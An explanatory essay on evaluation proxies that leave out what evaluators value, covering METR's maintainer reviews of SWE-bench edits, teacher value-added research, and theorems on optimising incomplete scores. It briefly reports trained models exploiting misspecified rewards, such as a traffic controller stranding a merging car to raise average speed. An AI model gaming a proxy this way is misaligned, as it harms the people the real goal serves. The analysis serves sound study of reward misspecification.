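# Evaluation proxies that leave out what evaluators care about, and whether reweighting repairs them

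## What is an evaluation proxy, and how does it leave something out?

An evaluation proxy is a score used in place of a fuller judgement. Schools use test scores to measure education, governments use gross domestic product to measure welfare, and universities use citation counts to measure the quality of research. The philosopher Neth, who gives these examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*, grants that proxies are useful because people can act on them when what they value is too complicated to measure. But a proxy can leave out something its users care about, meaning that the score does not depend on it at all.

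A coding assistant is an AI system that edits programs on request. Suppose its developer scores it only by the share of tasks on which the edited code passes a set of tests, which are small programs that run the code and check the result. Users want working code too, but they also want to be able to read and change it later, and they want the edit to leave the rest of the program working. Everything these users care about in the code is the *target*, and the pass rate is the *proxy*. Each aspect of the target, such as readability, is a *dimension*.

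Neth puts this in mathematical form, using a model that computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. A state of the world is a list of *n* numbers, one per dimension, and each dimension has a *floor*, the lowest value it can take. The target is a function of all *n* numbers. For the coding assistant, the target is $u(c, r, p)$, where $c$ is how well the requested change works, $r$ is how readable the code is and $p$ is how well the edit preserves everything else. The developer's proxy is $\hat{u} = c$, so it doesn't change however far readability falls. The model makes sense even if nobody can write $u$ down, which is usually the case.

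Some fields do have lists of dimensions. ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, has nine characteristics. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve code from language models, using four of these characteristics: correctness, maintainability (which includes readability), efficiency and security. Only 70 of the studies measured any quality dimension beyond the one they set out to improve.

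### Where the numbers come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The best-known coding benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), contains 2,294 real problems from twelve public Python projects and scores a model by the percentage it resolves. An edit counts only if it passes every test, including both those that failed before the fix and those that already passed. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix therefore scores the same as no fix.

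The median SWE-bench task has 51 tests that must keep passing, so SWE-bench partly measures whether an edit breaks anything else. The developer in the running example uses a cruder proxy than is common in practice. But readability doesn't affect a SWE-bench score.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that are scored separately and then combined. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each, and a language model judges which ones an answer meets. The answer's score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total. A rubric for the coding assistant might give 10 points for fixing the bug and 4 for clear names, and take away 8 for deleting an unrelated function. An edit that does all three scores (10 + 4 − 8) / 14, or about 0.43, regardless of anything the rubric doesn't list.

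The arithmetic after that step can also hide the difference between a harmful answer and a useless one. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each answer's negative score to zero, so the two can receive the same score. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows what it describes as the official protocol: it keeps the negative scores, averages over conversations, and limits only the average to the range from 0 to 1.

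A reward model is a neural network, usually an adapted language model, whose output is a single number for a prompt and an answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the network's probability that the chosen answer wins is

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

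and training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Developers then train another model, the *policy*, to raise this number. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) the developers of a family of reasoning models likewise treat their reward model's output as a proxy for quality. Omissions are harder to spot here than in a rubric, because there is no list to read. If the raters compared answers without looking closely at the code, their choices contain little information about readability for the network to learn.

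### Four defects

For most purposes, a proxy only needs to rank things in the same order as the target does. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve that order. A proxy can fail in at least four ways, which people often don't distinguish.

*The proxy omits a dimension.* For example, the pass rate omits readability. Tests check whether code behaves correctly when it runs, and *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes this as one of the axes of software engineering that professional reviewers check. Neth calls a proxy that depends on only some of the target's dimensions a *subset proxy*, and most of Neth's argument concerns this kind.

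*The proxy includes the dimension at the wrong weight.* Suppose the users' real target is $3c + r + 3p$, and the developer, who doesn't know this, adds the three up equally. One edit works fully, preserves everything and is ugly ($c = 1$, $r = 0.2$, $p = 1$). Another is beautiful but flawed ($c = 0.6$, $r = 1$, $p = 0.8$). The users prefer the ugly edit, 6.2 to 5.2, but the equal sum ranks the beautiful one higher, 2.4 to 2.2. Neth describes this case, an unweighted sum in place of a weighted one, without naming it. It can be called a *tradeoff proxy*, since it includes every dimension and only the relative weights are wrong. The right weights are hard to find. *CodeAssay* (2026), a coding benchmark, reports correctness, style and complexity separately and gives no combined score, on the grounds that the data cannot justify one set of weights over another.

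A proxy can include a dimension but measure it badly. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) measures maintainability with an index that a program computes from the code's structure. The paper acknowledges that this index ignores whether the names are good and the architecture is clear. Correctness can also be measured badly. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give the example of optimised code that passes every supplied test but has a subtle bug on an input nobody tested.

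*The proxy replaces the dimension with something correlated.* A developer with no measure of readability might reward short code, believing that short code tends to be readable. Neth calls this a *correlated proxy*, meaning that people care about one feature but score another because they believe the two go together. In a traffic simulation from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), the designers cared about commute time but rewarded average speed. The larger trained models kept a car from merging onto the highway, which raised the average speed but left the people in that car stuck.

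Neth's scheme has no separate class for bad measurement, because the model takes every feature at its true value. Pan and colleagues instead divide errors into misweighting, "ontological" errors (different quantities for the same concept) and errors of scope, such as monitoring speed on highways but not on local streets. They have no separate class for omission. One of their proxies, for managing an epidemic, ignores political cost altogether, and they class it as "ontological", along with the substitution of speed for commute time.

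The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. A maintainability index is arguably more a correlate of maintainability than a poor measure of it. Missing the bug on the untested input is bad measurement of correctness only if correctness is treated as a single dimension. If "works on empty input" is treated as a separate dimension, missing the same bug is an omission.

Omitting a dimension is mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero, since $\hat{u} = c$ is the same function as $\hat{u} = c + 0 \cdot r$. However, *reweighting*, meaning a change in how much each already measured dimension counts, can't repair the omission if the developer has never measured readability, because there are no readability scores to multiply. A developer can repair a tradeoff proxy by learning more about what users want, but repairing a subset proxy requires going back to look at the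 code.

### Two older names from educational testing

Testing specialists encountered these problems long before language models existed. Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two threats to *construct validity*, which is roughly whether a score means what people take it to mean. The construct is the ability or quality that the tester wants to know about, so it corresponds to the target.

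Messick uses the term *construct underrepresentation* for the threat to validity that arises when an assessment is too narrow and leaves out important dimensions or facets of the construct. The term also covers tests that include only some inputs. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses a related term for AI benchmarks, content validity, meaning that the tasks represent all the important aspects of what is being measured.

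*Construct-irrelevant variance* is the opposite fault, in which the assessment picks up something outside the construct and scores vary systematically because of it. The term covers systematic bad measurement and the part of a correlated stand-in that is unrelated to the real dimension. Using the wrong weights doesn't clearly fit either category.

Messick divides the irrelevant part into difficulty and easiness. A history test with needlessly hard prose lowers the marks of poor readers who know their history. A reading test on a passage that some pupils already know raises those pupils' marks. Both have close counterparts in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of a 500-problem version of SWE-bench that experts had already screened for faults. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that one of its models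 did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests added irrelevant difficulty by enforcing particular implementation details, so many correct fixes failed. One set of tests, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. The audit also found irrelevant easiness. For certain tasks, every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement, presumably because those tasks were in its training data.

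Messick holds that both threats are present in all assessments, and the coding case supports this. OpenAI's complaints concern tests that reject good fixes and models that remember the answers. A version of the benchmark without these problems would still not measure readability. Both threats also appear in trials of people working with AI tools, where *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of outcomes that cover only the part of the work that AI makes easier, and of scores that AI raises merely through fluency or length.

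Messick treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score and act on it, not of the test alone. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belong in a test of the broader construct that teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, a pass rate omits nothing if people only want to know whether a throwaway script runs, but it omits readability if they use it to judge code that a team will maintain for years. People who disagree about whether a proxy is incomplete may therefore disagree about what it is meant to measure.

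### Describing and optimising

People use scores in two ways. One is to describe things that already exist. For example, a company might report that 80% of a thousand edits from its coding assistant pass their tests. Reporting this doesn't change how readable the edits are. The other is to select or train things so that the score goes up. The company might generate a hundred candidate edits per task and keep the one that passes the most tests, or adjust the assistant itself until more edits pass. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the company selects or trains for a higher score.

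An omission can do more harm when a proxy is used for selection or training than when it is used for description. A description that leaves out readability misleads its readers, but selection or training changes which code gets written, and nothing in the process preserves readability. If clear names and tidy structure take effort that could go into passing tests, the code may lose them. Pan and colleagues' epidemic simulation shows a similar effect, with political cost missing from the reward. The larger model tightened restrictions well before there were public signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but a real public might not accept the measures. An incomplete score makes things worse only under certain formal conditions, and Neth is clear that optimising a proxy can improve matters for a while.

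A strong correlation between proxy and target doesn't guarantee that the proxy will remain reliable under optimisation, because people measure the correlation on things that exist before optimisation starts. Pan and colleagues found that training on a proxy could lower the true reward even though the two were strongly correlated in most of their cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) similarly treats benchmark scores and training rewards as one problem, because selection or optimisation can expose an existing mismatch in both. Benchmarks can also become targets themselves. SWE-bench Verified began as a description of what models could do and became a standard figure in product announcements, which gives developers a reason to raise it.

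Evaluators who suspect that a dimension is missing can try three broad repairs. They can reweight what they already measure, hoping that an existing measure, such as code length, will stand in for the missing one. They can add a term that measures the omitted dimension. Or they can change how they decide, for instance with a *gate*, a minimum that an item must meet on one dimension whatever its other scores are. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose something close to a gate for every requirement, each with its own threshold, so that a self-driving system cannot make up for hitting rare hazards by imitating routine driving more exactly. They also concede that choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions remains an open challenge. A readability threshold, for example, helps only if someone has thought to require readable code.

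## How far do scores differ from full human judgement?

One way to measure the difference is to show work that already has a good score to the people who would have to work with it. For code in a shared project, those are the maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, the screened version of SWE-bench.

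### Code that passed its tests

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one on pytest (which runs tests). Their three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 edits by five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of these edits. A maintainer accepted each edit or requested changes, as in ordinary work, and gave the main reason for any rejection. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each edit.

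A decision like this is a *holistic judgement*, an overall verdict that doesn't follow a fixed list of criteria. It comes much closer to the target than a pass rate does, because a maintainer can object to anything, but it is also noisy. To measure the noise, METR mixed in 47 human-written edits that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Much of the disagreement was about final details rather than poor work, since the maintainers rated the average human edit as about 90% of the way to being acceptable.

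METR therefore treats 68% as the most that anyone could expect and divides by it:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{share of edits accepted}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's edits, its adjusted rate is 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7), and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about 33%. METR's summary is that maintainers would reject roughly half of the edits that pass.

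The adjustment is reasonable but rough. Dividing by 0.68 assumes that the maintainers' only mistake is to reject good edits. If they also accept some bad ones, the true rate is lower than the adjusted one. METR's standard error also understates the uncertainty in the gap, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 edits, sampling error alone puts that figure between about 55% and 81%. By a rough calculation from METR's numbers, the gap would still be about 16 to 30 points across that range. The gap also appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest.

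Some features of the set-up favoured the models. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a real project would usually demand, and removed stray debugging files by hand. Other features disadvantaged the models. The maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks that normally accompany a review, and they may have recognised some human edits as code already in their project, which would raise the baseline and widen the gap. Maintainers also reviewed several models' solutions to the same problem, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

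METR repeated the analysis, counting an edit as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human edits met this standard, but the models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests, so fussiness about details doesn't explain the result either.

Maintainers rejected edits for three main reasons. Some edits had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem or fixed it with bugs. Only the quality complaints clearly concern a dimension that the proxy omits. SWE-bench's tests are supposed to catch the other two kinds of failure, so those rejections reflect a dimension that the proxy includes but measures badly. The 24-point difference therefore combines two defects that need different remedies, since more tests would catch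 more bugs and breakages but not verbose code.

The mix also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing edits that didn't work. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was only a little higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, because many edits that would once have failed the tests now passed them but were rejected for code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

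METR found what it calls weak evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing. Test scores rose faster than acceptance by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, which falls short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn acceptance rose faster than test scores. With five models, the evidence probably couldn't be much stronger.

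### Harder tasks and a stricter standard

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes a smaller study that gives more detail on which dimensions the tests omit. METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. Human developers had needed 20 minutes to four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, which the developers had written for their own solutions.

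The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its edits by hand, and judged that a maintainer could have accepted none of them as they stood. They checked each edit for five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Edits that failed the tests (11) | Edits that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
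| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle or unreadable code | 64% | 50% |

Only the first row differs much between the columns. Edits that passed the tests were far more likely to work than edits that failed, but their documentation and formatting were about as likely to be faulty. We would expect this if the test results don't depend on documentation or formatting, and if neither is correlated with whether an edit works. But only four edits passed, so each accounts for 25 percentage points, and METR warns that the sample is small.

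Many of the faults were easy to repair individually, but the edits were unacceptable because each of the 15 had at least three of the five faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish an edit that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task took its original author. These estimates are guesses by people who hadn't written the code, so they only roughly indicate how much work remained.

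The two studies differ too much to show that agents went from producing nothing usable in August 2025 to producing something usable half the time in March 2026. The human solutions in the August study changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March study. In August, METR's own staff did the reviewing, knew that an AI had written the code, and had no human edits to calibrate against. They also counted inadequate tests as a failure, which the March maintainers were told to ignore, and that fault alone would have disqualified all four passing edits. Zero usable edits out of four is also weak evidence by itself, because if half of all passing edits were usable, a sample of four would still contain none about one time in sixteen.

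Both projects in the August study have hundreds of contributors and strict rules. METR notes that agents might do better where documentation and formatting matter less, which again illustrates Messick's point about interpretation.

### Teachers and test scores

Economists have measured the same sort of gap in schools, with far more data. They often rate teachers by *value-added*, which is how much better a teacher's students do, usually on tests, than their earlier results and background would predict. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, Jackson (2016) examined what these test-based ratings leave out, using records of about 574,000 ninth-graders (aged about 14 or 15) in 872 North Carolina high schools between 2005 and 2012.

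Jackson needed a measure of skills such as motivation and self-restraint, which standardised tests don't capture well. The school records contained no direct measure, so Jackson built an index out of behaviour:

$$B = 0.38\,G + 0.31\,E - 0.15\,S - 0.21\,\ln(1 + A)$$

Here $G$ is the student's average grade, $E$ is whether the student moved up to tenth grade on time, $S$ is whether the school suspended the student, and $A$ is the number of absences. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures what several measures have in common. Jackson then calculated two ratings for each teacher, one from the students' test scores and one from their behaviour index.

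Teachers' ratings for raising test scores and for improving behaviour had a correlation of 0.22, so either one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. In *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, a summary for general readers in Education Next, Jackson reports that nearly 40% of teachers in the bottom third for improving behaviour were above average at raising test scores, compared with only 58% of those in the top third.

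The weak correlation matters more if the behaviour rating measures something important, so Jackson checked whether students went on to finish high school. Jackson rated each teacher on other years' students, so that no student's results were used for both the rating and the graduation outcome. A teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores, roughly the step from average to the 85th percentile, raised a student's chance of graduating by 0.12 percentage points. The same step in the behaviour rating raised it by 1.47 points.

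Suppose a school district ranked teachers by test scores alone to find the 10% who do most for graduation. Its top tenth would include only 20% of those teachers, compared with 10% by chance. Ranking by the behaviour rating would find 93% of them, but that figure is less impressive than it looks. The article describes the effects on graduation as predicted, at least for the worst teachers, and any prediction that gives behaviour twelve times the weight of test scores will mostly reproduce the behaviour ranking. The 20% still gives a fair idea of how much the district would miss, as far as the two ratings can show.

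Graduation is a proxy for what a good teacher does for students, and the index already partly reflects it, because a student who repeats ninth grade is behind schedule to graduate. Teachers can also influence some of the index's components without improving students' skills, by marking generously or not reporting misconduct. Jackson found similar patterns using tenth-grade marks, which the ninth-grade teacher doesn't award, so generous marking probably doesn't explain the result. But nobody was rewarding these teachers for the index at the time, and Jackson advises against using such measures directly to hold teachers to account.

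### Work that a client would accept

All the coding evidence above concerns models that developers have since replaced. For newer systems, the most useful evidence comes from evaluations based on human judgement. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth $144,000 in all. Human evaluators compare each AI-made result with a paid professional's. The main figure, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

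When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, and the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, lists 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. A client would therefore still prefer the professional's version of most projects, but agents have improved greatly by a standard that no automated test defines.

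The index also directly compares an automated score with human judgement of the same work. Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges instead. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the AI judge's score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8. Judging many of these projects properly requires inspecting the files in professional software. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was still flawed. Anyone scoring only the picture would miss the flaws, and AI judges are bad at operating the software needed to find them.

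Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried something similar with its own staff's work. The trial covered six models and 11 tasks, including graphic design and short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models earned 65% of the available rubric points on average. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including the two newer models in its title, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Those two models also lead Epoch's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

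An average over criteria doesn't show how much of the work is usable. A model that meets two-thirds of the criteria on every task may finish no task well enough, yet it gets the same average as a model that does two-thirds of the tasks perfectly and fails every criterion on the rest. METR's August reviewers saw the first pattern, in which each edit was partly right but none was quite finished.

### Code written and software released

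Organisations that adopt AI tools often have no holistic judgement to consult, only counts of activity such as lines of code or *commits* (sets of changes that programmers save to a project). The previous section called such counts correlated proxies, since nobody wants commits for their own sake. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far these counts depart from finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

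The effect of AI shrinks at almost every step towards a product. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits and worked on 1.5 times as many projects. They produced only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people can install. A manager who counted lines would therefore report a much larger productivity gain than one who counted releases.

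The 180% figure for commits includes autonomous agents, which the 30% figure for releases leaves out. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for these agents, which can't publish software themselves. Commits rose 140% for the two earlier generations of tools, so the like-for-like comparison is 140% against 30%, which is still a large gap.

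Demirer and colleagues explain it by bottlenecks. People still have to review, combine and release what AI writes, and they estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal shares, shows what that number means. If $X$ is the amount of code and $H$ is the human effort that turns it into a product, output is

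$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If $X = H = 1$, then $Y = 1$. Multiplying the code by 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises $Y$ to only 1.24. Even an infinite amount of code would raise it to just 1.26.

This makes the GitHub gap different in kind from METR's. The maintainers rejected particular edits because something was wrong with them, whereas much of the extra code here might be good but still waiting for review. Demirer and colleagues could infer quality only from how much people used the resulting software. They found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they examined, but no rise in total use of new apps during the apps' first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data don't show which explanation is right. The data also don't cover software that companies write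 for internal use.

### Overstated levels and mixed-up rankings

In METR's studies and with the AI judges, the score overestimated how much of the work people would accept. Such a score can still be informative. METR had maintainers review 31 edits that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid edit. The edits weren't a random sample, but they suggest that failing is strong evidence against an edit, even though passing is only moderate evidence for it. Value-added from test scores also predicts graduation, though much less well than the behaviour rating does.

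For many purposes people need the right order more than the right level, and here the evidence is mixed. The AI judges on the Remote Labor Index exaggerated every score but still ranked the models correctly. Among closer competitors the order can change. METR estimated, for each of its five models, how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it:

| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by maintainers |
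|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first in both columns. GPT-5 is second by the tests but tied with the oldest model by the maintainers' decisions, which fits the maintainers' complaints about its code quality. These estimates involve a lot of extrapolation, and METR uses them only to conclude that the tests give much longer times overall. A difference of two or four minutes between models could easily be noise.

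Anthropic's table contains a more recent example. AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work, has both a rubric score and an Elo rating. The Elo rating comes from head-to-head comparisons, so it can reflect differences that the rubric doesn't list. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on the rubric, 61.8% to 61.2%, but its Elo rating is 189 points lower. Under the standard formula, it would lose about three in four comparisons with Claude Opus 5.5.

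The gaps also don't show what the systems are capable of. METR gave each agent one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise an edit after a reviewer's comments. METR says it is not claiming a limit on the agents' abilities, and it expects that better prompting would remove many of the quality problems. The agents in the August study had only basic tools, and METR thought that project-specific instructions might have helped. On the Remote Labor Index, the mid-2026 results came from newer models with better supporting software, so not all of that gain came from the models. In METR's data, most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which SWE-bench does not score.

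## When does optimising an incomplete score make things worse?

Leaving a dimension out of a score doesn't always harm that dimension, as the gains in Claude Sonnet 4.5's code quality show. Whether optimising the score does harm depends largely on what has to be given up to raise it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises this in the model that Neth builds on.

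### A limited budget

A state is still a list of $n$ numbers, and its true value $u$ goes up whenever one of them goes up and the others stay the same. Each state also uses resources. If $K(s)$ is the amount that state $s$ uses and $M$ is the amount available, the possible states are those with

$$K(s) \le M \quad \text{and} \quad s_i \ge b_i \text{ for every dimension } i$$

where $b_i$ is the floor of dimension $i$. The cost $K$ also goes up with every dimension. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on AI safety, suggests thinking of the resource as money. For a coding assistant, it might be the computing time available for each edit.

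The score depends on only some of the dimensions and increases with each of those. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that an optimiser, which could be a person, an organisation or a training process, moves from state to state and eventually reaches the highest score the budget allows. They assume almost nothing about which states it passes through on the way.

By their Theorem 1, if the optimiser settles on a state, every omitted dimension is at its floor there. Suppose instead that it has settled on an edit whose readability is above the floor. Making the edit slightly less readable wouldn't change the score, which doesn't depend on readability, but the edit would then use fewer resources than the resource limit allows. Using the spare resources to make the edit work better would raise the score. The original edit therefore didn't have the highest possible score, so the optimiser can't have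 settled on it. The same argument applies to every other omitted dimension.

Stuart Russell had already made this point informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), where he wrote that a system whose objective covers only some variables will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared this to the story of King Midas. Theorem 1 proves that this always happens under its assumptions. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) complained that the result relies heavily on the assumptions of strict increase, and two simple cases show how heavily.

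Suppose a clear structure makes bugs easier to find, so that a moderately readable program takes less effort to get right than an unreadable one. If $c$ is how well the edit works and $r$ is its readability, the budget might be $c^2 + (r-4)^2 \le 100$. The highest possible $c$ is then 10, at $r = 4$. An optimiser that maximises only $c$ will keep readability at 4 rather than drive it to zero, because making the code less readable would use resources instead of freeing them.

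The other case is a score with a ceiling, such as a pass rate, which can't go above 100%. If the assistant can pass every test with effort to spare, the resources freed by making the code less readable can't raise the score. Optimisation then doesn't favour less readable code, but it doesn't protect readability either. The danger that Theorem 1 describes is greatest when the tests are hard enough to use up the whole budget.

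Neth points out that the proof never uses the assumption that true value rises in every dimension, so it also applies to correlated proxies. Suppose a developer rewards short code because they believe it tends to be readable, which makes readability the omitted dimension. If brevity and readability both take effort, optimisation will drive readability to its minimum, however strongly the two were correlated beforehand.

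### Four dimensions, two of them measured

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about four things: advertising revenue ($A$), the quality of users' engagement ($B$), the diversity of the content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). True value and the budget are

$$u = A + B + C + D, \qquad A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100$$

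Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers score the system by $A + B$.

Suppose every floor is zero and the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being. This state uses 90 of the 100 units. The optimiser first uses the remaining 10 units to increase $A$ and $B$, then lowers $C$ and $D$ together to free units for further increases.

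| State (A, B, C, D) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6, 6) | 6 | 18 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises at every step, while true value rises to its maximum of 20 and then falls well below its starting value. The starting point and path are illustrative, and other choices give different curves.

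True value peaks halfway because the budget depends on the square of each dimension. Raising a dimension from $s$ by one unit takes about $2s$ units of resource. At the start, giving up one unit of diversity frees about 12 units of resource, enough for about two more units of revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5), one unit of diversity frees enough for one unit of revenue. At (7, 7, 1, 1), another unit of revenue takes about 14 units of resource and a unit of diversity frees only about 2, so the system gives up about seven units of diversity for each unit of revenue. In the last step of the table, $C$ and $D$ lose two units in total and the score gains 0.14.

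On this path, true value doesn't drop below its starting level of 18 until the score reaches about 13.4, which is roughly 90% of its possible gain. People who stopped well short of the maximum would have been better off than if they hadn't used the score.

Whichever two dimensions are measured, those two end at 7.07 and the other two at zero, because the formulas treat all four alike. The floors matter more. They can't be below zero in this example, because the model requires a lower value on any dimension to take fewer resources, and the square of a negative number grows as the number falls.

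### How bad can it get?

Theorem 1 doesn't show that optimisation does any harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves say that having every omitted dimension at its floor may be optimal. Neth gives a two-dimensional example in which it is. The budget is $x + y \le 5$, true value is $x + 2y$, and the score is $y$ alone. A unit of $y$ uses as much of the budget as a unit of $x$ and adds twice as much true value, so the best plan is to put the whole budget into $y$, as the optimiser does. This could well be realistic if $x$ is the tidiness of a script that someone will run once and $y$ is whether it works.

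Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the harm is certain and unlimited. For every level of true value, the set of states that are worth at least that much and are feasible when the floors are ignored must be *compact*. For ordinary numerical dimensions, a compact set is one that includes its own boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. In plain terms, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad.

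If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete score will eventually take true value to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted dimension has a low enough floor. The theorem also includes the converse, that if the condition fails, some incomplete score has a route to its maximum along which true value keeps returning to a decent level.

The proof of the first half resembles that of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the states worth at least, say, 10, one has the highest score. If an omitted dimension can be lowered further in that state, as low floors guarantee, then lowering it allows a measured one to be raised, which gives a state with a higher score. This new state must be worth less than 10, because no state worth 10 or more scores higher than the old one. An optimiser that keeps raising the score will pass the old state's score, and every state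 it reaches after that will be worth less than 10.

Another of Neth's examples shows how large the loss can be. The budget is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, true value is $x + y$, and the score is $x$. The best state has both dimensions at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. If the floor of $y$ is zero, the optimiser ends with $x$ at 4.25 and a true value of 4.25. If the floor is −10, it ends with $x$ at 4.32 and a true value of about −5.7. If the floor is −100, true value falls to about −95.7. Almost all the gain in the score comes by the time $y$ falls to zero, but the optimiser keeps lowering $y$ because doing so still raises the score slightly.

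Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a common situation that satisfies the compactness condition, namely diminishing returns. They define the *sensitivity* of a dimension as the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it:

$$\text{sensitivity of dimension } i = \frac{\partial u / \partial s_i}{\partial K / \partial s_i}$$

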